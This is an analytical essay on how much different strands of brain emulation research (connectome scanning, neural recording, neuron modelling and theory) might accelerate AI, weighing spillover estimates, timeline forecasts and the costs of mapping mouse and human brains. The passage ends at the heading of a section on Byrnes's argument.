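# Which parts of brain emulation research would speed up AI the most

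## The four components of brain emulation research

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to copy a brain into a computer. Researchers would map a particular brain in fine detail, build a model of its parts and how they interact, and run the model on a large computer. If the copy were good enough, it would behave as the original would have. Nobody has yet emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal, but much current neuroscience moves toward that goal, whether or not the researchers intend it to.

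Brain emulation research might help people build more capable AI even if it never produces an emulation. A brain is a working example of general intelligence, and partial knowledge of how it works might be enough to improve an artificial system. Capabilities spillover is how much sooner more capable AI arrives because of work done for brain emulation. It probably differs a great deal between four kinds of research: scanning brain tissue and tracing its wiring, recording the activity of living neurons, building and running neuron models, and working out how neurons compute and learn.

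Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron passes its signals on at synapses, contact points where a spike in one cell usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to spike. Synapses vary in strength, and their strengths change with experience. Most neuroscientists regard this capacity for change, called plasticity, as the main physical basis of learning and memory. The cortex is the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and in humans it is responsible for much of perception, planning and language. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a mouse brain about 70 million and a fruit fly brain about 140,000.

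### Emulations, brain-inspired AI and language models

The usual definition of emulation comes from the roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). It defines a simulation as something that mimics a system's outward results, and an emulation as something that also mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce those results.

Sandberg and Bostrom strictly define the difference between simulation and emulation in a footnote. In their definition, a system has a state x(t) that changes under inputs I according to a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X(t) and rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the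 states. An exact match of this kind is probably impossible for brains, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain.

Researchers have not settled how detailed the copy must be. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants thought the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks ion channels, neurotransmitters and the products of cell metabolism. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) still lists this among the central unresolved questions.

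The same paper uses a large language model to show why the internal causes matter. A model trained on one person's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led the project, told the Allen Institute that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators. That fits the definitions above, under which a model that imitates behavior without reproducing its internal causes is a simulation but not an emulation.

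Brain-inspired AI borrows principles or parts from brains without copying any individual brain. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the roadmap, calls it neuromorphic AI and describes it in The Conversation as having "elements cribbed from biology" without full biological realism. Bostrom says people already know that the brain is a neural network, learns through reinforcement and handles perception in a hierarchy. AI has already borrowed these ideas, and he thinks perhaps a few more basic principles remain to be found.

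Brain-inspired AI only has to be useful, so a finding could give AI developers all they want even if emulation researchers, who have to copy the brain faithfully, are still decades from their goal.

### One cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

The largest piece of mouse brain anyone had densely reconstructed by 2025 was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or more than 4,000 per neuron. It is useful for showing what the four components do.

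Scanning begins after the animal dies. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. A cube of this size yields tens of thousands of slices and, at a resolution of ten nanometres in every direction, 10^15 image points. Software then aligns the pictures and follows each neuron's branches from slice to slice, and human proofreaders correct the places where it has merged two cells or split one. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. Making such maps is called connectomics. No other method shows which of the 120,000 cells connects to which. But the map is a still picture of dead tissue, and electron microscopy gives little information about molecules, such as which neurotransmitter a cell uses, which receptors sit at a synapse or which ion channels line the membrane.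 These molecules do much to determine how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a neuron fires.

Neural recording measures the activity of neurons. Two neurons with much the same wiring may respond quite differently to a moving edge in front of a mouse's eye, and researchers could not tell this from the connectome alone. They also need recordings to check a finished model against. To get both wiring and activity from the same cube of tissue, they have to record first, because scanning destroys the tissue. In calcium imaging, a fluorescent indicator inside neurons brightens when they are active, so a microscope can film many of them together. Researchers have followed about a million cortical neurons in mice this way, but the films typically run at 1 to 30 frames a second, too slow to separate individual spikes. Electrode probes time spikes to the millisecond but reach only hundreds to a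 few thousand cells. Optogenetics uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off while researchers observe others, which can reveal cause and effect.

Simulation engineering turns these data into a working simulation. The modeller first chooses how much detail to include in each neuron. The simplest common choice is a unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. More detailed models divide each branching cell into many compartments and calculate the flow of ions through each. The connectome determines which units connect. The modeller tunes the remaining parameters until the activity resembles the recordings, then tests the model on recordings that weren't used for tuning. If the model fails this test, something is missing from the data or the neuron model. Scanning and recording alone cannot show whether the data collected so far are sufficient to produce the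 activity.

Computer hardware is not the obstacle to simulating a piece of tissue this small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron requires 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, so the whole cube would need roughly two to four gigabytes, which a laptop has. Much larger simulations are possible. Dueweke (2025) describes one of an entire mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with each neuron split into many compartments.

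A model of the cube could pass its tests with every synapse fixed. It would capture the forward dynamics, which are how neurons respond to their inputs over milliseconds to seconds, but it would not learn. To learn, it would also need the learning rules, which govern how neurons and synapses change with experience over minutes to days. One well-known candidate rule strengthens a synapse when the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell and weakens it when the order is reversed.

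Theory is the work of finding such rules and explaining what the circuit accomplishes by following them. Theorists want to know what this patch of visual cortex computes, why its layers connect as they do, and how half a billion synaptic changes together improve the mouse's vision. The answer, if there is one, might be a rule that fits on a page. The connectome of this cube describes only one mouse, but such a rule could be used in a machine that has nothing else in common with a mouse.

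### Three capabilities or four

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the field into three capabilities and do not count theory separately. The capabilities are recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and what they call "emulation and embodiment" or computational neuroscience, which covers building the model and connecting it to a real or simulated body. The 2008 roadmap had three stages: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and simulating the model. It did not treat recording from living tissue as a separate stage, because Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that researchers could deduce how neurons function from a sufficiently good scan. Recording has since become a main branch of the work because that deduction has turned out to be hard.

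Both schemes group the engineering of neuron models with the study of how neurons compute. That is reasonable for planning an emulation, but it hides the distinction that probably matters most for judging spillover. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulation has little need for an understanding of the whole system. It needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Researchers could in principle have all of that "without gaining an insight" into how the parts produce intelligence. They also say that an understanding of the whole system, if anyone reached it, could likely be used to produce AI.

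The separation is not complete. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that nobody will achieve an emulation without some functional understanding, if only to know which data to collect. Learning rules are hard to classify because a lasting emulation must include them as local rules, but an AI developer might also want to know them. How soon an emulation project would need them depends on its goals. On the website of their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" as one that covers nearly all the neurons, follows an accurate connectome, distinguishes cell types, uses at least simple spiking neurons and runs on the timescale of spikes. This definition does not require the model to learn. The 2008 roadmap requires the full range of learning only at a later level of success, at which the emulation shows all the behaviour typical of its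 species.

Few people work on these components with emulation as their goal. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and that the total is probably still below 5,000 if people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. A short companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), gives a lower estimate, suggesting that everyone focused specifically on emulation could fit in a single workshop room. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that one large funder could change what the field works on.

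The companion summary states more definitely that the main barrier is the need for "more and higher-quality experimental data", not hardware or algorithms. Nobody has recorded a whole brain at the level of single cells in any animal. The nearest attempts covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the roughly 300 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Datasets that combine recordings and a connectome from the same individual are even rarer. According to the summary, researchers could still emulate animals with fewer than a million neurons within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. At the scale of a mouse or a human, physical limits on recording will probably force researchers to extrapolate from partial data.

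### How the worry about AI arose

The concern about spillover came from people who were otherwise attracted to emulation. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argued that emulations might be a safer starting point than artificial general intelligence designed from scratch, because they would be relatively familiar and might share human values. They would also provide more time to design safety measures. If the leading project were four years ahead of its rivals and could run emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, it would have four thousand years of working time.

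Salamon was least certain about whether anyone could make emulation come first. In the talk, Salamon named three inputs to emulation: hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience. All three would also speed up brain-like AI, and Salamon left open whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more. Salamon thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, and so a natural place for extra funding. That guess matters because computational neuroscience includes the theories an AI developer could most easily use. If the bottleneck is experimental data, as Zanichelli and colleagues now think, then money meant to speed up emulation would go first to microscopes and recordings. That looks somewhat safer, at least until the data lead to theories.

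The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up the same question at a two-day workshop after its 2011 Singularity Summit. The workshop's report gave a roughly 14% chance of a "win", meaning a good long-term outcome, if the first AI was de novo, meaning designed by people rather than copied from a brain. Even so, the group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. According to the report, neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive before whole brain emulation. The tiebreaker was that a push on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner, which participants thought would lower the chance of a good outcome. The 14% figure should not carry much weight, because it came from an exercise whose design, by the report's own account, had many shortcomings. The recommendation also concerned emulation technology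 as a whole, and did not rule out that some parts of it might be worth speeding up.

Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in 2014, in the book *Superintelligence* and in his article for The Conversation. He thought the technology would produce a crude emulation, a distorted and only roughly human mind, before it could copy a person faithfully, and that even before then the effort would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI". He considered this a bad route to machine intelligence because its builders could succeed with "less than full understanding" of what they were building. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the relevant part of the book, describes the two technologies as coupled, so people who try to build an emulation may get neuromorphic AI instead. Emulation's possible safety advantages, such as inherited human values and a slower transition, would then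 be lost.

This position is in some tension with Bostrom's statement in the same article that emulation would require very sophisticated technologies but no new deep theoretical breakthrough. If emulation can do without deep theory, it is not obvious what would spill over to AI. Most likely, researchers would learn more along the way than emulation required. Sandberg and Bostrom gave an example in 2008, when they wrote that emulation work could help AI if cortical microcircuitry and learning rules could be simulated efficiently as a general learning system. On that reading, the coupling argument is mainly about neuron models and theory. It applies to scanning and recording only to the extent that their data make those models and theories possible.

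The policy idea behind the debate is differential technological development. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced it as an alternative to trying to halt technology. A society that cannot prevent a dangerous technology may still be able to slow it, or speed up protective technologies, so that the protective ones arrive first.

Supporters of emulation appeal to the same principle as its critics. The announcement of the Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) proposed that a large acceleration of emulation or brain-computer interfaces might produce a "re-ordering", with human-aligned software intelligence in place to lessen the risk from unaligned AI. This works only if the money spent brings emulation forward by more than it brings forward the AI that emulation is supposed to precede. Spending on a faster microscope could meet that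 condition even if spending on a theory of cortical learning did not.

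## What capabilities spillover is and how it can be estimated

Measuring the capabilities spillover from a piece of brain research means comparing when AI would reach a given level of ability with and without funding for that research. Nobody can observe both dates, so any estimate of spillover depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

Accounting for what would have happened without the brain research usually makes the spillover smaller than it first appears. AI engineers might have found the same idea on their own a year later, in which case the research brought that idea forward by a year and AI as a whole by less. Another funder might have paid for the same work. Spillover could be negative if a brain project hires people who would otherwise have built AI.

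Spillover is a measure of how much research would speed up AI, not of whether the speedup would be harmful. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes asks the broader question of whether accelerating a technology raises or lowers the chance that the transition to superhuman AI goes well. Answering it also requires knowing what kind of AI would arrive sooner.

### Four routes from brain research to AI

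Most people who worry about spillover are thinking of an algorithm, such as a learning rule or a circuit design, that an engineer could build into an AI system. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis and colleagues (2017) argue that a newly found kind of biological computation would be an excellent candidate for use in AI if it proved critical to some cognitive ability. They also see a benefit in validation, because evidence that the brain uses an existing engineering technique is a reason to persist with it. According to *Brain-inspired learning in artificial neural networks* (2023), a review that favours borrowing from the brain, neuroscience has seldom given AI ready-made solutions and has more often raised good questions about how animals learn.

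A dataset can help AI before anyone understands it. Developers might train a network to reproduce recorded brain activity, or search a connectome for wiring patterns worth trying. A connectome published this year will also still be available when someone, or some AI system, learns how to use it.

The third route is a tool or a chip. Much of the equipment, such as machines for slicing tissue, is no use to an AI developer, but computer hardware for running model neurons could be. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, argues that conventional processors will eventually hold back systems that learn from spikes, and that neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's way of computing, could run them with less energy. Such a chip would speed up AI only if it beat the mainstream chips on which companies already spend enormous sums.

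Spillover through people and money is the hardest kind to trace. A large grant pays to train students in machine learning and data analysis, and some of them later join AI companies. A fashionable field also attracts investors, including those who back brain-inspired AI companies. This kind of spillover can happen even if the research fails.

### The average dollar and the next dollar

Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of neurons, and nearly all current AI descends from them. This history is strong evidence that neuroscience has contributed a lot to AI on average over about eighty years, but weak evidence about what another $100 million would do, which is what a funder needs to know.

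The next dollar spent on neuroscience could contribute much less to AI than the average dollar has. The simplest ideas about the brain are already in textbooks, and AI developers can now test thousands of variations without consulting a biologist. According to an essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, many recent advances in AI have moved away from neuroscience as a source of inspiration, and this trend will probably continue. Citations are loosely consistent with this. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traced references in AI papers from 1950 onward and found that modern AI research refers most strongly to mathematics and computer science. But researchers don't always cite what influenced them, and they stop citing ideas that everyone has absorbed.

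Emulation research could also contribute more to AI than past neuroscience has. In a forum exchange titled *The relative importance of existing insights extracted from neuroscience*, one participant treats the declining influence of past findings as an important indicator, but agrees that more detailed brain measurements might produce a different kind of insight, more directly useful to AI. Emulation research aims to make such measurements, so its effect on AI may be hard to predict from the record of older, coarser neuroscience.

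### An estimate of less than a day

Opinions on the size of the spillover differ widely. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems on the way to emulation would be "quite bad", because it is easier to get some capabilities out of a brain than to copy one. By contrast, an appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo posted on the forum LessWrong by the user djbinder, estimates that a $100 million investment in emulation would speed up AI by only about 0.8 days.

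The calculation multiplies two fractions. The first is neuroscience's share of AI progress, which djbinder puts at 3% in the central estimate. The second is the share of relevant neuroscience that $100 million would buy. Djbinder puts annual world spending on the relevant fields (systems and computational neuroscience, connectomics and cellular biophysics) at $1 billion to $2 billion, so $100 million is about 7% of a year's total. The product is 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days. The low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days.

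The memo's table labels these results "per year of AI timeline". That label is wrong for a single investment, as a few lines of algebra show. Let T be the number of years until AI reaches the chosen level, F neuroscience's share of progress, N the relevant spending per year and I the investment. Over the whole period neuroscience contributes F × T years of progress, and the field spends N × T dollars to produce it. The investment's share of that contribution is:

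(F × T) × I / (N × T) = F × I / N

The time until AI, T, cancels, as djbinder says in the text. A longer wait leaves more progress for neuroscience to contribute to, but it also makes $100 million a smaller share of total spending. The estimate is therefore 0.8 days in total, whether AI is five years away or twenty. A reader with a twenty-year timeline who took the label literally would multiply by twenty and get 16 days. The label would be right if the funder spent $100 million every year.

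The second fraction is less certain than its range suggests, because the memo uses three different figures for annual neuroscience spending: $0.5 billion in the main text, $2 billion to $4 billion in the estimate of the first fraction, and $1 billion to $2 billion in the estimate of the second. The lowest figure comes from the 2025 emulation report, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* describes it as total global funding for basic neuroscience over the past 20 years. That cannot be right if the computation-relevant part alone receives more than $1 billion a year. According to djbinder, the appendices are less polished than the memo, and the AI model Claude wrote most of them.

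### If AI needs something only the brain can supply

Djbinder's central estimate assumes that neuroscience contributes small improvements to AI at a steady rate. Djbinder also considers the possibility of a single large contribution: current AI methods stall, the missing idea is in the brain, and neuroscience is the fastest way to find it. Djbinder supposes a 20% chance of such a discovery per decade and a gain of five years if it happens. The expected gain is 0.2 × 5, or one year per decade, which raises neuroscience's share of AI progress from 3% to 10%. Djbinder considers this estimate generous.

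The answer rises from 0.8 to about 2.6 days if the second fraction stays at 7%. The table shows the results when the spending figure also changes.

| Assumption | Neuroscience's share of AI progress | What $100 million buys | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 3% | 7% | 0.8 days |
| Relevant spending of $3 billion a year | 3% | 3.3% | 0.4 days |
| Relevant spending of $0.5 billion a year | 3% | 20% | 2.2 days |
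| Breakthrough case | 10% | 7% | 2.6 days |
| Breakthrough case, spending of $0.5 billion | 10% | 20% | 7.3 days |

The results differ by a factor of almost twenty, but none is longer than about a week. Even with the smallest spending figure, the formula would give a month only if neuroscience were responsible for about 40% of AI progress.

The average of 2.6 days is misleading in the breakthrough case, because almost every investment of this size would achieve nothing. At djbinder's central spending figure, $100 million is about 0.7% of a decade's funding. Its proportional share of a 20% chance of a breakthrough is 0.14%, or about one chance in 700 of bringing AI forward by five years. Someone who thinks AI arriving five years earlier would be disastrous could reasonably object to taking that chance, even if they accept the average.

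Whether a few days is negligible depends on what it is compared with. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a six-week delay in training its next model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but suspects that this estimate is slightly too low. On these figures, the breakthrough case would roughly undo the two-to-three-day postponement, and the central estimate would undo about a third of it.

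Djbinder expects emulation to come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), and estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI would also shorten the wait between the two by 0.2 to 0.3 months, or six to nine days. That is roughly ten times the central spillover estimate, but about the same as the 7.3 days in the last row of the table. An emulation supporter who also believes in a hidden breakthrough therefore cannot treat the spillover as negligible.

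### How well the premises hold up

The 3% rests partly on djbinder's table of twenty major deep learning innovations, sorted by how much neuroscience influenced them. Only two have a strong link: the neural network itself and the convolutional network, an image-recognition design that applies the same small filter at every position in a picture. Five have a weak link, including temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from the gap between successive predictions of reward. The other thirteen, including all seven dated 2015 or later, have none. Among these thirteen are backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's connections, and the transformer, the design behind language models. From the table, djbinder infers that neuroscience's contribution was 20% over the whole history on a generous count, about 5% over the past 15 years, and almost nothing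 over the past five.

Experts disagree about how to classify even the best-known examples. *The brain as a blueprint* says that breakthroughs in neuroscience "in large part" made deep learning's advances possible. Gershman (2024) argues in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain and that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

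Gershman's account of the convolutional network, which drew on both biology and engineering, shows why the classification is hard. Hubel and Wiesel recorded from cells in visual cortex and found that the patch of the visual field each cell responded to varied a good deal in size and shape. Fukushima based an artificial network on their work in 1980, but assumed that the cells within a layer were shifted copies of one another. Although this engineering simplification contradicted the recordings, it made the network practical by greatly reducing the number of values it had to learn.

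Temporal-difference learning has a similar history. Sutton and Barto published a major paper on animal conditioning in 1981 and returned to largely the same evidence in 1990. Only the 1990 publication used the temporal-difference algorithm, which Sutton had worked out in between by clarifying the engineering problem. Gershman argues that if the animal data had been enough to suggest the algorithm, the algorithm should have appeared in 1981. The finding that dopamine neurons behave much as the algorithm predicts came later, in 1997.

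A deeper problem is that counting innovations by origin gives the neural network the same weight as a minor training trick, when the first might be worth decades of progress and the second a few weeks. It also gives neuroscience full credit for an idea that engineers might have found soon afterward, and none for the validation that Hassabis and colleagues describe. These errors bias the estimate in different directions. The table is reasonable evidence that recent AI has needed little from neuroscience, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a 1% contribution from a 5% one.

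Djbinder also cites spending as evidence. The world spends $100 billion to $200 billion a year on AI research and development, and perhaps $2 billion to $4 billion, or around 2% as much, on computation-relevant neuroscience. If neuroscience contributed far more to AI than its share of spending, djbinder argues, AI companies would be making an enormous mistake by not moving tens of billions of dollars into it. Djbinder admits that companies may neglect speculative research because they want quick returns, but doubts that this could explain so large a mistake.

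The argument has some force, since companies must decide where to spend each additional dollar. But a company cannot keep a published finding about the cortex to itself, so it has good reason to let governments fund the research and then read the papers. Private spending could therefore be low whether neuroscience was useless to AI or useful and freely available. The spending share seems to me better evidence that companies expect no quick, exclusive payoff than that neuroscience supplies about 2% of AI progress.

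The most important premise for comparing the four components, that every dollar of relevant neuroscience contributes equally, is probably false. As an illustration, if one-tenth of the spending produced all of the benefit to AI, then in the breakthrough case $100 million spent in that tenth would bring AI forward by about 26 days, and the same sum spent elsewhere would have no effect. The real difference would be smaller, because $100 million would be about 70% of that subfield's annual budget, so returns would diminish, and because theorists depend on data that other people collect. Still, a difference of this kind between components could easily outweigh every correction in the table above.

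The size of an investment also matters. By djbinder's estimate, $100 million would match all other spending on emulation worldwide over the next three years. An investment that doubles a field could open up work that nobody was doing before, and an average drawn from the field's past is a poor guide to such work.

### How AI progress in late 2026 changes the estimate

AI is now speeding up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models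 are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR's result was the largest single reason Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

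If these forecasts are even roughly right, new neuroscience has very little time to contribute. Hubel and Wiesel published their first recordings of this kind in 1959, and the first practical convolutional network came 30 years later, in 1989. Djbinder's algebra assumes that money yields its benefit before AI arrives, but if AI is two years away and the lag is longer than that, the benefit is zero. A breakthrough also cannot save five years when fewer than five remain. If AI research runs at twice its old pace while neuroscience's pace stays the same, neuroscience's share of progress falls by about half, which reduces the central estimate from 0.8 to 0.4 days.

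AI will also speed up neuroscience, but perhaps not as much. Djbinder quotes Max Schons as doubting that AI's gains will multiply across the many steps of an emulation project. The main bottlenecks involve handling biological tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast this can be done.

The breakthrough case also depends on current methods stalling. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation research, describes a future in which using AI to do AI research is not cost-effective, so progress requires new insights that "may very well have to come from the human brain". METR's findings make that future less likely. If the chance of a breakthrough from neuroscience were 5% per decade instead of 20%, the estimate for the breakthrough case would fall to about 0.6 days, slightly less than the central estimate.

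Capable AI also raises the estimate, mainly by making brain data easier to use. Gershman argues that researchers can't find a computational principle in neural measurements without first having a theory of what to look for. Such theories have been scarce, but AI systems could propose many and test each one against existing connectomes and recordings. A delay like the thirty years between Hubel and Wiesel's recordings and a working network might then shrink to months, and scanning and recording would be less safe than they look when only human theorists can interpret the results.

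On short timelines, I expect the same AI researchers would mostly look for better algorithms without using the brain, because experiments on a computer are faster than experiments on a mouse. A long pause in AI development would make the brain a more attractive source of algorithms, because laboratories would have years to collect data and strong AI systems would already exist to analyse them. Djbinder thinks emulation is most likely to be worth funding under a global moratorium on AI, which is also when the spillover could be largest.

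## Scanning and connectomics

A connectomics project produces microscopes and chemical methods, software that traces neurons, and a wiring map. The microscopes and the software could speed up AI only if they were useful outside neuroscience. The map might help more directly, because it describes a working brain. Most of the argument over whether connectomics is safe to fund is about the map, but the cost of the earlier steps determines how many maps researchers will make and how soon.

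### Electron beams and swelling gels

Ordinary light microscopes cannot separate objects closer together than about 200 nanometres, and some parts of neurons are ten or twenty times smaller than that. Electron microscopes can show finer detail because electrons have far shorter wavelengths than light. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, put the gain in resolution at ten thousand times or more and call electron microscopy the most successful method so far.

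Untreated brain tissue shows almost no contrast under an electron beam, so technicians first soak it in heavy metals such as osmium, which stick to cell membranes. They then set the tissue in resin and shave it into slices with a diamond knife. In a transmission microscope, electrons pass through the slice to a camera on the other side. In a scanning microscope, a narrow beam sweeps across the surface while a detector collects the electrons that come back, and the fastest machines sweep dozens of beams at once. According to the Allen Institute, researchers cut the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex into more than 27,000 slices and took 150 million images.

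Expansion microscopy, which dates from 2015, enlarges tissue so that a light microscope can show details that would otherwise be far too small. Technicians soak the tissue in the ingredients of a gel, similar to the absorbent material in nappies, and anchor the tissue's proteins to the gel as it sets. They soften the tissue with heat or enzymes so that it won't tear, then add water, which makes the gel swell and moves the proteins apart while keeping their arrangement. Repeated rounds can make the tissue about twenty times longer in each direction, or 8,000 times larger in volume, so a mouse brain of half a millilitre would fill about four litres.

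Expansion also makes molecules visible. With electron microscopy, researchers can tag only one or two proteins in each slice. In expanded tissue, they can use glowing antibodies to tag four to six kinds of protein at a time, or up to about 20 with repeated staining. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation, uses the same idea to make tracing easier by getting each neuron to produce its own combination of proteins, a barcode that software can use to determine whether two fragments belong to the same cell. According to E11 Bio's own figures, its imaging costs a tenth as much as electron microscopy at similar resolution and speed.

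### The cost of scanning and checking a whole brain

Djbinder's memo measures scanning in scope-years, the work one microscope does in a year of continuous running. At 10^15 image points per cubic millimetre, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10^17 points. The fastest electron microscopes record 100 million to 200 million points a second. At the higher rate, one machine would need 2.5 billion seconds, or about 80 years, to scan a mouse brain, and a human brain is about 2,400 times larger.

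Expansion microscopy is slower on the microscopes researchers have mostly used for it. One team imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of tissue, measured before expansion, in 6.5 hours, or about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate one thin layer at a time, can record 56 times faster, but not yet at the resolution connectomics needs. The last row of the table assumes engineers will solve this problem. The mouse figures for expansion apply djbinder's rates to a 500 cubic millimetre brain.

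| Method | Mouse brain (scope-years) | Human brain (scope-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 80 | 190,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, current microscopes | 370 | 900,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, faster light-sheet microscopes | 7 | 16,000 |

Electron microscopes of this kind cost $0.5 million to $10 million each, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years. At those prices, imaging a human brain would cost from about $40 billion to more than $1 trillion. Djbinder estimates a cost on the order of $100 billion, compared with about $4 billion for the faster form of expansion microscopy.

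Checking the traced neurons has so far cost much more than scanning them. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons quotes a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, for a complete mouse connectome. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years, or 100 microscope-years, which is close to djbinder's figure. Human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 for each of 70 million neurons. Schons puts the current price of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000, so the estimate assumes that proofreading will become cheaper.

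Mouse neurons take longer to proofread than fruit fly neurons because they are larger and have more branches. According to Schons, a proofreader needs 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron but can need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. At that rate, a fly's 140,000 neurons would take 23 to 35 years of full-time work. This is consistent with Fortune (2023), which reported that the fly map took 30 collective years and almost 3 million corrections, even though AI tracing had made the job 50 to 100 times faster. At 40 hours per neuron, proofreading one mouse brain would take about 1.4 million working years.

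These costs are falling quickly. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tracing tool that cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. That would reduce the proofreading cost in the Wellcome estimate to between $90 million and $260 million, roughly the same as the imaging cost. Schons thinks a full mouse map could take about five years, and gives its cost as $100 million in one place and the low hundreds of millions in another. Schons extrapolates a cost of about $100 billion for a human brain.

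A complete mouse connectome looks possible in the early 2030s, but a human one would probably arrive too late to affect AI unless governments pause AI development for a long time. Until a human connectome exists, AI developers could learn only from animal brains and small samples of human tissue.

The microscopes themselves have no obvious use in building AI and are more likely to help other biologists. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose lab took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, now wants to apply the same fast imaging across biology. Any effect on AI would come later, through the extra wiring maps that cheaper microscopes make possible. How much a funder worries about faster microscopes should therefore depend on how dangerous they think those maps are.

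### What tracing software has taken from AI

Tracing software usually starts with a neural network that estimates whether each image point belongs to the same cell as its neighbours. Later steps join the points into fragments and the fragments into neurons.

Most of the techniques come from mainstream AI. PATHFINDER's main advance is a network trained on thousands of neurons that people have checked. When the software proposes joining two fragments, this network scores whether the result has the shape of a real neuron. Another Google tool, MoGen, produces artificial neuron shapes as extra training data. Google Research explains that it uses flow matching, a technique that AI developers also use to train image generators. AI is also changing how the microscopes work. With SmartEM, which the Harvard Gazette (2026) describes, an electron microscope takes a quick, poor image of the whole sample,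 and a neural network then picks out the synapses and unclear regions to scan again more slowly.

Connectomics has influenced AI in at least one important case. In 2015 three researchers at the University of Freiburg introduced the U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to capture its overall content and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that preserve fine detail. They designed it for biomedical images, and one of its first tests was a public contest to outline neurons in electron microscope images. Several years later, the U-Net became the core of the first widely used diffusion image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

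The U-Net came out of work on tracing neurons, but it probably didn't speed up AI much. Its designers also tested it on ordinary microscope images of cells, so they would very likely have arrived at it without connectomics. Many newer image generators have replaced it with transformers, and language models never used it.

The software that connectomics groups write for themselves is more specialised. For the mouse cortex project, Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues built CAVE, which lets many people correct the same map at once and tracks the versions. The McGovern Institute's *All the connections* (2025) credits CAVE with extending proofreading far beyond the three labs that led the project. An AI company would probably have little use for it. Connectomics is a small field that adapts methods from the much larger field of AI, so it will mostly import ideas, and additional spending on tracing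 is likely to make maps cheaper and do little else.

### Byrnes's argument about trained parameters

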